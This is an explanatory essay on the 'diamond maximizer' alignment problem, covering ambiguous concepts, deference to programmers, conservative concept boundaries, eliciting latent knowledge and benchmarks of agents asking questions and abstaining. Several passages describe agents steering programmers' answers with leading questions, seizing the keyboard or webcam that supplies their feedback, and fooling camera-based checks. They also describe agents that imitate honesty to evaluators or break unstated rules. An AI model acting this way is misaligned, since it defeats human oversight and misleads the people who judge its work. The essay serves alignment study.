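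Even a model that matched people's answers perfectly would reproduce their indecision. The 449 items come from a 1978 study by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, who questioned the same people twice, a month apart, and found that they often changed their answers about borderline items. A model might correctly predict that 60 people in 100 would call hexagonal diamond "diamond", but an agent deciding what to build would still need a rule for acting on that fact about usage.

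Models can also miss a doubtful case when the description hides it. In an old story, Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes produces a plucked chicken. In 2026 Armstrong gave Claude Fable 5 a disguised version that described only a small, pale, rather stupid "fellow" held by the neck. The model recognised the allusion to Plato but insisted that the fellow was human. This was a single prompt, which Armstrong admits was misleading, so it is weak evidence of how often models make such mistakes. But a maximizer's search would tend to find even rare ones.

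Finally, a system can learn what a word means without acquiring the corresponding goal. A model that describes diamond perfectly may still, when trained to act, learn to pursue something that only accompanied its intended target in training, as the CoinRun agent did. Builders could connect the two by having the agent maximize whatever the model judges to be diamond, but the agent would then have an incentive to find products that the model mistakes for diamond.

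## Deferring to people

An agent that doubts whether hexagonal diamond counts could ask the people who gave it the goal. A search of the agent's model for diamond may turn up several matches, and the agent could optimise for a probability-weighted mix of them, "as if it were uncertain of which match were the true one". Arbital's article on ontology identification recommends asking the programmers instead, especially if the matches call for different strategies, as cubic, hexagonal and simulated diamond do.

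### What an answer is worth

If asking the programmers uses no resources, and they answer truthfully before the agent has used any, the agent can make the highest-scoring product in each of the four situations from the earlier example.

| What counts besides cubic diamond | Probability | Best product | Units | Probability × units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.495 | Cubic | 100 | 49.5 |
| Hexagonal only | 0.495 | Hexagonal | 300 | 148.5 |
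| Simulated only | 0.005 | Simulated | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Both | 0.005 | Simulated | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |

The last column adds up to 10,198 units. Without answers, the agent makes simulated diamond and expects 10,000 units, so asking adds 198. If simulated diamond is not an option, an agent with an answer expects 200 units (an even chance of 100 or 300) and an agent without one expects 150, so asking adds 50.

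A question about simulated diamond is worth 148.5 units by itself. A question about hexagonal diamond is worth nothing until the agent has heard "no" about simulated diamond, because until then it would make simulated diamond whatever the reply.

A gain of 198 is also small compared with 10,000. The agent would give up no more than about 2% of its resources for the answers, although without them it is 99% likely to make no diamond. Waiting also lowers the score, because Yudkowsky's scoring counts how long each atom stays in place. If the products would last a billion years, the agent would wait up to 19 million years for a reply. But if it found a way to store a billion times as many simulated units, the answers would still be worth only 198 units, and it would wait about a week.

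An agent that measures its results as a share of the best possible score behaves more sensibly. It expects a share of 0.66 without answers and 1 with them, so it would give up about a third of its resources to get those answers.

People also make mistakes. Suppose the programmers say simulated diamond doesn't count, but their answers on this question are wrong one time in ten. The agent's probability that it does count falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 900. A million units of simulated diamond still have an expected value of more than 1,100, compared with 150 for hexagonal diamond, so the agent makes simulated diamond anyway. The programmers' "no" would change the agent's choice only if they were wrong less than about once in seventy times. Deferring therefore has to mean acting on the answer, because an agent that merely adds the answer to its evidence may overrule the people it has consulted.

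### Noticing that there is a question

The agent also has to realise that its goal is ambiguous. Arbital's *inductive ambiguity* retells an old fable about a neural network trained to spot camouflaged tanks. Every photograph with a tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph of empty forest on a cloudy one, so the network learned to recognise bright pictures instead.

Asking about borderline cases wouldn't necessarily have exposed the mistake. The program might show its user random patterns of medium brightness. The confused user would label them "not tanks", and the program would conclude that only very bright pictures contain tanks, making its wrong concept more precise. Similarly, a diamond maximizer that had learned "clear, hard carbon" could spend months asking about cloudier and cloudier stones and never mention how the carbon layers stack.

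The agent needs to notice that several simple concepts fit its examples and ask which one its teachers meant. One suggestion in the article is to block the concept a program has already learned and see whether it can learn a different one from the same data. Aligned AI's ACE later did something similar with two classifiers that disagree.

In a comment there, Christiano doubted that the difficulty lies in noticing. He argued that a moderately sophisticated system could predict what a person would say about two proposed classifications of a new case, so the question seems to be about motivation. He would try to build systems that respect people's preferences about when to ask. This is convincing for the tanks, where any user who understood the problem could say which concept they meant, but less so for a case where the person has no answer to predict.

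### When the answer doesn't exist yet

The main assumption behind the figure of 198 is that the answers exist before the agent asks. That is reasonable for simulated diamond. The programmers probably meant to exclude it, even if they never thought about it, and they can report what they meant.

The programmers may never have meant anything about hexagonal diamond. If past use of the word "diamond" leaves the case open, their reply decides it. The agent can still forecast the reply, and if "yes" and "no" are equally likely, it still expects 200 units. But the agent doesn't learn what it should have been making all along, because either product would have been a permissible reading of the goal. Asking moves the choice from the agent to its programmers, which may matter a great deal to them, but the calculation of expected units doesn't measure that benefit.

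A decision can depend on how the agent phrases the question. Programmers are more likely to say yes to "Does diamond still count if its layers stack differently?" than to "Does carbon count if it lacks diamond's cubic structure?", though both accurately describe the same crystal. What the programmers consider first could also matter. Those who had just accepted a crystal with 90% hexagonal layers would find it awkward to refuse one with 100%, whereas those who had started from IUPAC's definition might have refused both.

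The answer also depends on who gives it, and a group can contradict itself even if each member is consistent. Suppose three programmers agree that a new material is diamond if it is close enough to ordinary diamond in both structure and hardness. Ana thinks hexagonal diamond is close enough in both, Ben only in structure, and Carla only in hardness. If the agent asks them whether hexagonal diamond counts as diamond, they vote no by two to one. But if it asks about structure and hardness separately, they vote yes on each by two to one, which implies that hexagonal diamond does count.

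An agent that scores more for one reply than another has a reason to steer the reply. Suppose a leading question raises the chance of a "yes" on hexagonal diamond from 50% to 90%. The agent's expected score rises from 200 to 280, so it gains more from steering the answer than it gained from asking. Raising the chance of a "yes" on simulated diamond from 1% to 2% would add nearly 10,000 units, about fifty times what the agent could expect to score from honest answers.

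The agent has an incentive to influence the reply only if it believes that the reply *makes* the substance count as diamond. If it treats the reply as evidence about something already settled, a leading question only makes that evidence less reliable. Arbital's list of future work therefore includes a requirement that the agent treat the boundaries of what it values "as a historical fact" that its later choices can't affect. A related item is an analysis showing that the agent has no motive to arrange the world so that its goal is resolved in a particular way. Both properties would have to be proved for a future design, which the article doesn't supply.

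For hexagonal diamond, there may be no historical fact to defer to. The programmers could create one by wording a question in advance and defining the boundary by the answer they would have given on the day they switched the agent on. The agent can't change what they would have said that day, so it could only try to work it out. This removes most of the incentive to steer their answer, but it also ties the programmers to their earlier views. If they thought harder about crystal stacking ten years later and changed their minds for good reasons, the agent would treat the new view only as evidence of the old one, and perhaps weak evidence.

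Scoring by shares is another way to avoid this problem. Once the programmers have answered, the agent can reach the maximum share of 1 whichever answer they gave, so the maximum gives it no reason to prefer one answer. It might still prefer an answer it could carry out more reliably.

### Finding the programmers

An agent that asks its programmers for help has to know who they are. This is easy until its model of the world changes, which is when it most needs help. In a hypothetical example from Arbital, an agent complains, "My preference framework said that programmers were made of carbon atoms", when all it can now find are quantum fields. Identifying its programmers now raises the same problem that the agent wanted their help with.

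Defining the programmers by the agent's inputs, for example as whatever sends text through a particular keyboard, avoids the reference to atoms. But the agent can take over the keyboard and type the replies itself, as the picture-loving agent took over its own webcam. A definition that still works after someone replaces the keyboard has to refer to people in the outside world, and the regress returns. Arbital advises recording the dependence either way. It also suggests that programmers may be unusually easy to find by description, as the agents that caused the AI's code. That description survives a change in physics, though it might also pick out a program that wrote part of the code.

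Christiano gives the same reply as for "diamond", that the agent can relearn the word under the new physics in the same way it first learned it. This is a good answer to the regress as Arbital states it. People went on recognising their colleagues after physicists discovered the nucleus, and an agent that had learned "programmer" from years of messages, voices and names would have plenty of evidence that didn't involve carbon. But the reply works only if the agent learned the word well enough to begin with, and someone has to decide how much to trust the first, crudest stage of that learning, because every later question relies on it.

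Deferring to programmers also raises edge cases for the word "programmer". The original staff may retire or sell the company, leaving it unclear who counts. A detailed simulation of a programmer is a harder case than simulated diamond, because "programmer" may be one of the words, like "friend" and "philosopher", that Chalmers thinks still apply in simulations. If a simulated programmer counted, the agent could ask a thousand copies the question, wording it differently for each, and keep the answer it preferred.

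### Do language models ask?

Agents built on language models can already ask their users questions, and several teams have measured whether they do. The teams usually take a task with complete instructions, remove something important, and give the agent a way to ask for it. A second language model, which has the missing information, plays the user.

An early study, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), shortened the descriptions of 500 software faults and found that models almost never asked about the missing details unless told to. When they were required to ask, they succeeded up to 74% more often than when they didn't ask. Most models were also bad at telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at it, with 84% and 89% accuracy.

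By 2026 the models differed more in how often they responded with questions. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested five models on 285 incomplete versions of long tasks. GPT-5.2 responded with a question in 97% of its attempts at one group of tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash never did in another group. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could cause more trouble than deleting it, because models sometimes detected the gap left by a deletion but made confident wrong guesses about the vague phrase. They may do the same with "diamond", which looks like a complete instruction.

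*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) hides three to five gaps in each task, most of which the agent can discover only as it works. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the instructions. Models that solved 86–91% of these tasks with full information solved 5–39% when they had to decide whether to ask. OpenAI's models mostly failed to notice the gaps. Claude sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, which supports Christiano's view that noticing is only part of the problem.

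The same team also trained a smaller model, giving it 0.3 points for each relevant question, deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and adding a further reward for covering more of the gaps. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, so it had apparently learned something general about when to ask.

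*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these experiments, with 20,160 runs. It combined five models with four harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and context. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked questions in 27% of runs under one harness and in about 9–11% under the other three. The harness affected the rate more than the model did.

Their most worrying result concerns missing restrictions. When the instructions left out what agents were not allowed to do, agents finished 77.5% of tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, and broke an unstated rule in every task they finished. Agents can carry on without knowing a restriction, though a missing goal tends to stop them. "Don't count simulated diamond" is a restriction, so a maximizer that had never received it would meet no obstacle that prompted it to ask.

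The table gives success rates in per cent. It includes a test from *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) in which one model asked the questions and another repaired the software. The first two rows count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Test | Full instructions | Incomplete, no answers | Incomplete, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 |
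| Trinh and colleagues, databases, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | Near 0 | 39.3 |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues, software, questions from GPT-5 | 41.6 | 22.4 | 35.6 |
| Huang and colleagues, missing goal, average of all systems | 76.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 (estimate) |

The last figure is an estimate because those agents never received replies. Huang and colleagues assumed an agent that asked would have done as well as the same system did with full instructions.

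Answers clearly help, but in all these tests the answer existed in advance. Trinh and colleagues rejected any gap without a single correct resolution. One of their requests is to list "countries in the Middle East". Different users would list different countries, but the simulated user has one official list. Pu and colleagues also excluded requests with several valid readings. The experiments therefore test agents on questions like the one about simulated diamond. They don't show what an agent does when its question leads the user to make up their mind, or whether it words the question to get the answer that suits it.

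### Slow answers and conflicting ones

Even when an answer exists, the person asked may not have it. In *Asking What Matters*, only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were about information missing from the short description but present in the full one. Others were about information the agent already had, or internal details that someone reporting a fault would be unlikely to know. The team trained a small model, CLARITI, to generate questions that mattered and that users could answer. Its success rate was 36.8%, slightly better than GPT-5's, with three questions per task instead of five. When the team left answerability out of the training, the success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than with no questions.

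Questions also take up people's time. Pu and colleagues say that questions can interrupt people, cause delay and reduce trust, and that an ideal agent asks only when the information is worth more than these harms. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that its user was waiting to help or that its user was a busy executive. It sensibly asked the executive fewer questions, 124 compared with 266, but the executive got worse work. The benefit from asking, measured in partial credit, fell from 25.6 percentage points to 16.7.

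Questions that people have to decide can take a long time to settle. Chemists took about a decade to agree to call isotopes forms of one element, and the FTC took 62 years to drop "natural" from its definition of diamond. By then, ISO had published a standard that still required diamonds to be natural. An agent that asked both bodies whether a laboratory-grown stone was a diamond would have heard "no" from both in 2017, but "yes" from the FTC and "no" from ISO in 2019.

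A maximizer that could choose whom to consult would choose the FTC, because the FTC's answer lets it manufacture diamond. Its builders would therefore have to name the authority in advance and specify what happens if that authority is divided or changes its position. They would also have to specify what the agent does while it waits for an answer. If it may not act without one, it could be idle for a long time.

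A reversal by the builders matters less when the agent can convert what it has already made. If they accepted hexagonal diamond and later changed their minds, the agent could use heat and pressure to turn the crystals into cubic diamond, losing only energy and time. An agent that expected its instructions to change would therefore have reason to prefer products it could convert.

The builders could save time by giving the agent a general rule instead of judging each material separately. The rule "Count any crystal in which every atom has four carbon neighbours" would include hexagonal diamond, all the mixed stackings and the sixteen-atom structure found in a simulation. It would also include BC8, which the builders may not have considered when they gave the rule. Case-by-case answers avoid that surprise, but the agent can invent new crystals faster than the builders can judge them.

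## Keeping to clear cases

An agent that can neither work out a doubtful case nor get an answer about it may be able to do without that case. Under a conservative policy, the agent acts only on clear cases, meaning things that every acceptable refinement of its concept includes.

In the three-product example, a conservative agent makes 100 units of cubic diamond, which count as diamond whichever possibility is true. It forgoes hexagonal and simulated diamond, although both have higher expected totals. Even if the program could store a billion times as many simulated units, the agent would ignore them as long as it was uncertain whether they counted. It also doesn't have to decide how much a simulated unit is worth compared with a real one.

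An agent that scored each outcome as a share of the best possible result also made cubic diamond, but only because hexagonal diamond had at most an even chance of counting as diamond. If that chance rose above about 60%, the agent would switch to hexagonal diamond. A conservative agent would keep making cubic diamond until hexagonal diamond was a clear case.

The policy also works well when the boundary of a concept is vague. Nobody can say at what percentage of hexagonal layers a crystal stops being cubic diamond. The agent doesn't need to know, because it can stay far from the boundary by growing crystals with hardly any hexagonal layers.

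However, the policy restricts only what the agent makes. A conservative diamond maximizer would still turn all the carbon it could reach into cubic diamond, including the carbon in people. The builders must first choose one sense of "diamond", because an agent that accepted only stones that both engineers and jewellers call diamond would have nothing to manufacture.

### A boundary drawn close to the examples

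An agent that learns its concept from examples has no list of refinements to compare. In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, Yudkowsky proposes that such an agent look for a simple rule that covers as few things as possible.

In the article's first example, someone has a kind of number in mind. They say that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. Several rules fit all seven answers.

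| Rule | Accepts 7 | Accepts 9 | Accepts 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | Yes | No | No |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | No | No | No |

A learner that selects only for the simplest accurate rule will choose the odd numbers and so accept −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, while one that selects only for narrowness will choose the list of four and never accept anything new. Yudkowsky wants a rule something like the middle two.

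The same article applies this to food. An AI has seen five burritos and five other things, and must make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If it learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, that rule doesn't exclude poison. The builders could add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin to the negative examples, but the AI might still use ricin or, if they ruled that out too, a radioactive isotope of iodine. None of the five good burritos was poisonous, so Yudkowsky hopes that a narrow rule would exclude all poisons without the builders having to think of each one.

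A reader asked whether this just meant a simple classifier that avoids false positives. Another reader wrote out a version that penalizes a false positive a hundred times as heavily as a false negative and also penalizes complexity. But "odd numbers" produces no false positives among the seven answers, so the heavier penalty never applies. Yudkowsky replied that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives. The problem is that the examples may be ambiguous in ways the builders don't know about, and then the AI lacks the information to work out what they meant and can only stay very close to the things they approved.

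Ordinary training does the opposite. As *Open-Category Classification* explains, a classifier with two categories typically divides the whole space of possible inputs between them. Each category extends far beyond the training examples, so even an unfamiliar input is assigned to one of them. An agent trained on mined diamonds, with graphite and glass as negative examples, could learn the rule "carbon with four carbon neighbours" and accept hexagonal diamond. A conservative learner would have reason to add "in a cubic lattice", because every diamond in its training examples had one.

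Yudkowsky extends the idea from products to methods. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them rather than assemble it with microscopic machines. A planner that had watched people carry boxes across a room in a computer game would still walk after gaining the power to fly. A diamond maximizer with this restriction would use presses and vapor-deposition chambers, and would not take planets apart for their carbon. It could also mark the unusual steps of a plan and show them to its users before acting.

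### Loopholes in "conservative"

Yudkowsky warns that a powerful agent may find loopholes in the restriction itself. Suppose the agent's test for clear diamond wrongly passes one unsuitable product in a thousand. An agent that invents a million unsuitable products will find about a thousand that pass, and if any of them takes fewer resources than diamond, a maximizer will make it. The test has to be reliable for the products the agent's search finds, which are likely to be the ones the test wrongly passes.

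The article suggests treating a product as exceptional if it is the only one that passes the test and has whatever special property the agent is searching for. But anything the agent plans is special in some way, if only because the agent planned it, so this rule might exclude everything.

Christiano (2016) proposed something that sounds similar: the AI would form a probability distribution over what "burrito" means and make the object most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like object. In the three-product example, this also selects cubic diamond, which is certain to count. Yudkowsky answered that maximizing a probability can lead to extremes too. If the rejected burritos were stale, the AI might remove every trace of staleness and end up with something unlike any burrito. It might also make an object whose appearance somehow convinced people that it was a burrito. The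 first worry is weak for diamond, because a flawless crystal is still diamond, but the worry about a convincing appearance applies equally.

Christiano also doubted that conservative concepts needed separate work. He assumed that the builders had a reliable judge, a process they could run to decide whether something was a burrito. A system rewarded by that judge would have a strong incentive to learn what "definitely a burrito" meant and to make only that. The judge could be stronger than the producer, because it might check only 1% of the products and so could use perhaps fifty times as much computation on each.

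This is more convincing for diamond than for burritos, because a laboratory can check a crystal's elements and lattice, while checking a burrito requires knowing every poison. But the judge can still check only what its builders thought to define. If a laboratory tests only for carbon atoms with four bonds each, it would pass hexagonal diamond, and a stronger judge using the same test would pass it with more confidence.

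### A diamond in a vault

The best-known research problem involving a diamond also leaves out doubtful cases. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each sequence of actions it considers, then carries out one whose predicted picture looks good to people. The picture could look good because the diamond is safe, or because a thief has swapped it for a fake or put a screen in front of the camera.

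The AI's predictions are accurate, so it must represent the screen internally. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training it to report such facts. The obvious method is to add a component, called the reporter, and train it on questions that people can answer confidently. The reporter might learn to translate what the AI knows into human terms, but it might equally learn to predict what a person would conclude from the video. These two reporters give the same answers in training and differ only when the video misleads everyone.

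The report's problem statement requires each question to be "unambiguously about something 'out there' in the real world". An appendix on what it calls narrow elicitation adds that the right answer should be "unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening in the world". Asking whether a thief has taken the diamond meets this standard, but asking whether some new arrangement of carbon is diamond does not.

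The restriction is partly practical, since every method ARC had examined failed on questions with plain answers, and there was no need to argue about borderline ones. It also rests on a claim about safety, that if things are going well, people are plainly alive and healthy. Once that becomes debatable, something has already gone wrong, and a careful AI would have avoided that future without needing to classify it. People could leave harder questions about what they want to their wiser future selves.

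The appendix gives several borderline examples. If an AI builds a strawberry from scratch, it may be unclear whether the result is a strawberry, since nobody has specified which patterns of atoms count. But people can still ask where a strawberry came from. One picked from a plant has a history they understand, which leads back through seeds and older plants to plants that existed before the AI did anything strange. Similarly, if someone replaces a chair piece by piece between 7:05 and 7:06, it may be debatable whether it is the same chair, but it would be plainly false to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

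Tracing a stone's history works well for ARC's guard, because the owner has one stone that everyone agrees is a diamond and wants to know whether it is still there. A diamond maximizer has to make new material, and knowing that a new crystal came out of a press doesn't settle whether it counts as diamond. Keeping to clear cases therefore limits the guard very little but may limit the maximizer a great deal.

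The problem is hard even when the questions are clear. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method that relies on feedback and looks only at an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that predicts its evaluators' verdicts can behave exactly like an honest one throughout training. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that examine an agent's internal workings, and it doesn't show that honest agents are unlikely. But a conservative agent could likewise learn to make what its builders would *judge* to be clear diamond, including good fakes.

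### Repeating a safe step

Alex Flint, an alignment researcher, and a co-author responded to ARC by asking what would follow if someone solved the problem. They considered an automatic procedure that takes a predictive model and a set of questions people have answered, and produces a reporter. They required two things of it:

- Safety: the reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no". It may answer "no" when the truth is "yes".
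- Generalisation: the reporter correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the set that people could answer.

Without the safety requirement, random answers would do. Without the generalisation requirement, the reporter could memorise the examples and answer "no" to everything else.

Let C be all the cases in which the question has a true answer, and E₀ the easy ones. For the vault, E₀ might contain only plans that use a single piece of machinery. The procedure produces a reporter that says "yes" to some case outside E₀. By the safety requirement that "yes" is correct, so the researchers can add the case to their training data. They now have a larger set, E₁, and can train a new predictor and run the procedure again. If one reporter never wrongly says "yes" and another never does either, a system that says "yes" whenever one of them does is also safe. The answered cases therefore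 grow:

E₀ ⊂ E₁ ⊂ E₂ ⊂ …

The process stops only when the researchers can't find a predictor whose workings contain the information for a further step. If they can always find one while any case remains, the process stops only at C, where the system answers every case correctly. Flint and the co-author did not show that the process would reach C.

They found this result implausible, because people sometimes have to adjust a concept when they meet something new, and the way they adjust it depends on what they want it for. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could have extended "licensed" in more than one sensible way, and they chose according to their purposes.

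A system that extended people's concepts indefinitely would have to make many such choices correctly. Its training data contained only factual answers about easy cases, so it is unclear where it could have learned about people's purposes. The builders might prefer a system that stops when a case becomes too unfamiliar. But Flint and a co-author argued that knowing when to stop also requires knowledge of people's values, because the system must recognise which changes would lead people to revise their concepts.

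They had hoped to prove that no such procedure could exist, but said they had found no formal proof of impossibility and no formal contradiction. They argued informally that safe automatic extension from a narrow set of examples is too much to expect.

### The mirrored dog

In the discussion that followed, one of them gave an example of a dangerous change that is hard to recognise. Suppose a robot operates on a dog and moves every atom in its body to its mirror-image position. The dog looks healthy, and each organ works. But many molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms, and digestion depends on handedness. The mirrored dog can't use any food on Earth, so it starves. An owner who had never heard of handed molecules would be baffled by the death, and even an examination of the body might show nothing wrong.

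If the robot does the same thing to the diamond in the vault, it is still a diamond, and nobody minds. Diamond's lattice is identical to its mirror image, so hardly anything changes except the outline of the stone and the position of its flaws.

Moving or turning an object is harmless in both cases, but mirroring is harmless in only one. An agent therefore can't rely on a list of permitted geometrical changes to know where to stop. A builder could forbid mirroring altogether, with little loss in the case of diamond, but other changes would remain that nobody had thought to forbid.

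The example shows that the robot needs some knowledge of values, but not much, which is a narrower conclusion than the one Flint and the co-author drew. Most of what the robot lacks is knowledge of biology. If it can predict that the dog will starve, it only needs to know that owners want their dogs alive, and a language model trained on ordinary text has surely learned that. Hexagonal diamond is a harder case, because an agent could know everything about the material's chemistry and everything the agent's builders had ever wanted and still not know whether to stop.

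### Partial boundaries and repeated guesses

Commenters on the argument disputed the assumption that every case has a true answer. One wrote that if the diamond has been taken apart and reassembled molecule by molecule, there may be no fact about whether it is still *the* diamond. The true boundary can be partial, leaving some cases neither "yes" nor "no". A reporter would then answer the easy cases and some of the hard but clear ones, and say "ambiguous" to the rest. A planner looking for a plan marked "yes" would favour futures in which the diamond was plainly safe, so it would never need answers to the ambiguous cases.

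This is another form of the conservative policy, and it removes much of the paradox. The repeated procedure would stop once it had covered the clear cases, without having to invent answers for hexagonal diamond. Flint and the co-author had allowed questions to be restricted to cases with objective answers, so another commenter thought they had changed the subject when they moved on to cases that depend on people's purposes. A smaller version of their worry remains, because someone still has to build a reporter that can tell an ambiguous case from a clear one.

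Other commenters objected that repetition can't create information. If a system has already drawn every justified conclusion from its examples, labelling new cases itself and training on those labels teaches it nothing more about what people meant. Flint and the co-author agreed that no procedure could beat the best possible inference from the original data. They replied that the data might already contain enough information to reach distant cases, and that the repeated steps would only work out the consequences. This is possible in principle, just as a few axioms can imply many theorems. But it doesn't help when the examples lack the relevant information, and examples of mined stones don't show whether hexagonal diamond should count as diamond.

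The procedure might also run forever without reaching anything interesting. One commenter imagined a reporter that decides whether essays are about astrology and, each round, learns to ignore one more blank space at the end. The vault's reporter could likewise accept a stone one milligram heavier each round, meeting the generalisation requirement every time without ever getting near a new crystal structure. The reply conceded that a better requirement would measure the proportion of remaining cases the system solved.

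The steps would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. If each is safe with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the chance that a hundred in a row are all safe is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Flint and the co-author suggested accepting a case only when several reporters agreed, each trained on different sensors, such as a camera and a microphone. A commenter pointed out that the reporters could share the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would add little. Another proposed giving less weight to a system's own guesses than to the original answers, so that its confidence fell as it moved away from those answers. This met with approval in the reply and is probably the most useful suggestion in the exchange, because an agent whose confidence falls with distance will stop somewhere, even if nobody has told it exactly where.

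### How well classifiers notice unfamiliar things

A conservative agent has to notice when something lies outside its examples. Researchers working on image classifiers call this out-of-distribution detection, and how well it works depends heavily on how much the unfamiliar things differ from the examples.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a difficult test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet, a standard set of pictures in 1,000 categories. They found 655 labelled pictures that belonged to none of the categories. One, labelled as an electric ray, shows a fish called a Denison barb. The team set each detector to accept 95% of the pictures that did belong, and measured how many of the 655 it wrongly accepted.

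Every combination of model and detector accepted at least 51%. With one strong classifier and the best detector for each test, the error rate was 1.2% on an older set of plant pictures, 48.2% on the hardest of the older sets and 65.0% on the new one. The new set is hard by design, since each picture had once misled the people who labelled ImageNet. But a maximizer's search would also tend to find products that resemble the real thing.

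The errors depended most on what else the model had to compare a picture with. The table gives results for SigLIP2-g, which matches pictures with written names.

| Names the model could consider besides the 1,000 categories | Pictures wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 71.8% |
| Words from a general database of English | 68.9% |
| Close relatives of each category, listed by a language model | 51.3% |
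| The correct names | 6.0% |

So the model could usually detect the difference once it had the right alternative for comparison. An agent that has the concept of hexagonal diamond is far more likely to detect that a crystal isn't cubic than one that has only "diamond" and "not diamond". This helps little with crystals that nobody has yet described.

The usual detectors may have a deeper problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that some measure uncertainty instead of unfamiliarity, while others measure how unusual an input's internal representation is. A classifier can have low confidence about a dirty but ordinary gem and high confidence about a crystal unlike any in its training data. Larger models and more data didn't solve the problem.

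### How well language models hold back

Language models can decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Larger models were hardly better at declining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at it by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often represent internally that a problem can't be solved, yet go on to answer it.

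Models have since become much better at not guessing about facts. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the firm that runs the test, reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the ranking with a score of 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly. Since the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model must answer roughly 12% wrongly and decline about 9%, so it still guesses on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right.

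A low rate of wrong guesses is not impressive by itself. In Artificial Analysis's earlier standings from 2026, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined to answer nearly every question it didn't know. A diamond maximizer could be similarly safe by never making anything.

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model cautious without making it give up too readily. They gave it 1 point for a correct solution, none for a wrong one and c points for stopping, with c between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of success is p, an attempt earns p points on average, so it should attempt the problem only when p is greater than c. With c at 0.8, it should be more than 80% sure of success before trying.

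Standard training often failed to produce this behaviour. In a maze with an easily reached safe square, agents trained with c at 0.3 or more soon went to the safe square every time. Once an agent almost always stops, it hardly ever succeeds, and so has almost no experience from which to learn that success pays better. The team changed the training objective to

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

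The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rare, which maintains the incentive to solve the task. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. The model abstained on at least 73% of attempts, nearly all of which it would otherwise have got wrong.

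These results are encouraging for questions that have answers, but a conservative agent also has to recognise questions that have none. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that this takes a different signal. In five models, an estimate of whether an answer was likely to be wrong did not identify the unanswerable questions. An agent may therefore have well-calibrated confidence that a crystal is hexagonal and still fail to recognise that "Is hexagonal diamond diamond?" is an open question. Arora's method couldn't easily teach it to do so, because a trainer needs to know the right answer to score an attempt.

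### What caution costs

The conservative agent's 100 units are safe, but they may be a small part of what was possible. The agent can reduce the loss by asking people about the cases it leaves out, but this helps little if it turned all its carbon into cubic diamond on the first day. Holding some carbon back would let it make other forms if people later approve them, though under Yudkowsky's scoring by time, unused carbon adds nothing to the score.

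A less obvious drawback is that the agent may treat accidental features of its first examples as essential. In the number example, a narrow rule stopped at 19 only because nobody had mentioned a larger number. Before 1905, the largest known gem diamond was the Excelsior, at a little under 1,000 carats. A learner that kept strictly to the range of its examples would have rejected the 3,106-carat Cullinan, which miners found that year, though nobody doubted that it was a diamond. Such a limit would be a nuisance for a maximizer, which would have to make many medium-sized stones instead of a few large ones.

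The agent has to let some features vary, or it could make only copies of stones it had seen. Yudkowsky's simplicity requirement helps somewhat, but a rule requiring a natural origin is about as simple as one requiring a cubic lattice. Unless the builders say which features matter, the agent still has to extrapolate.

New physics could leave an agent with no clear cases. If the agent, like AIXI-atomic, had learned to think of carbon atoms as having no parts, nothing in our world would still fit its concept of diamond exactly, and keeping to clear cases would make it stop producing diamond.

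## What diamond shows about human values

Alignment researchers studied diamond because it seemed easier than anything people care about deeply. Arbital's article on ontology identification argues that if nobody can keep an agent aiming for diamond when its model of the world changes, it probably can't be done for far more complicated values either. Similarly, if even the concept of a material leaves some new cases undecided, concepts such as person, health and death presumably do too.

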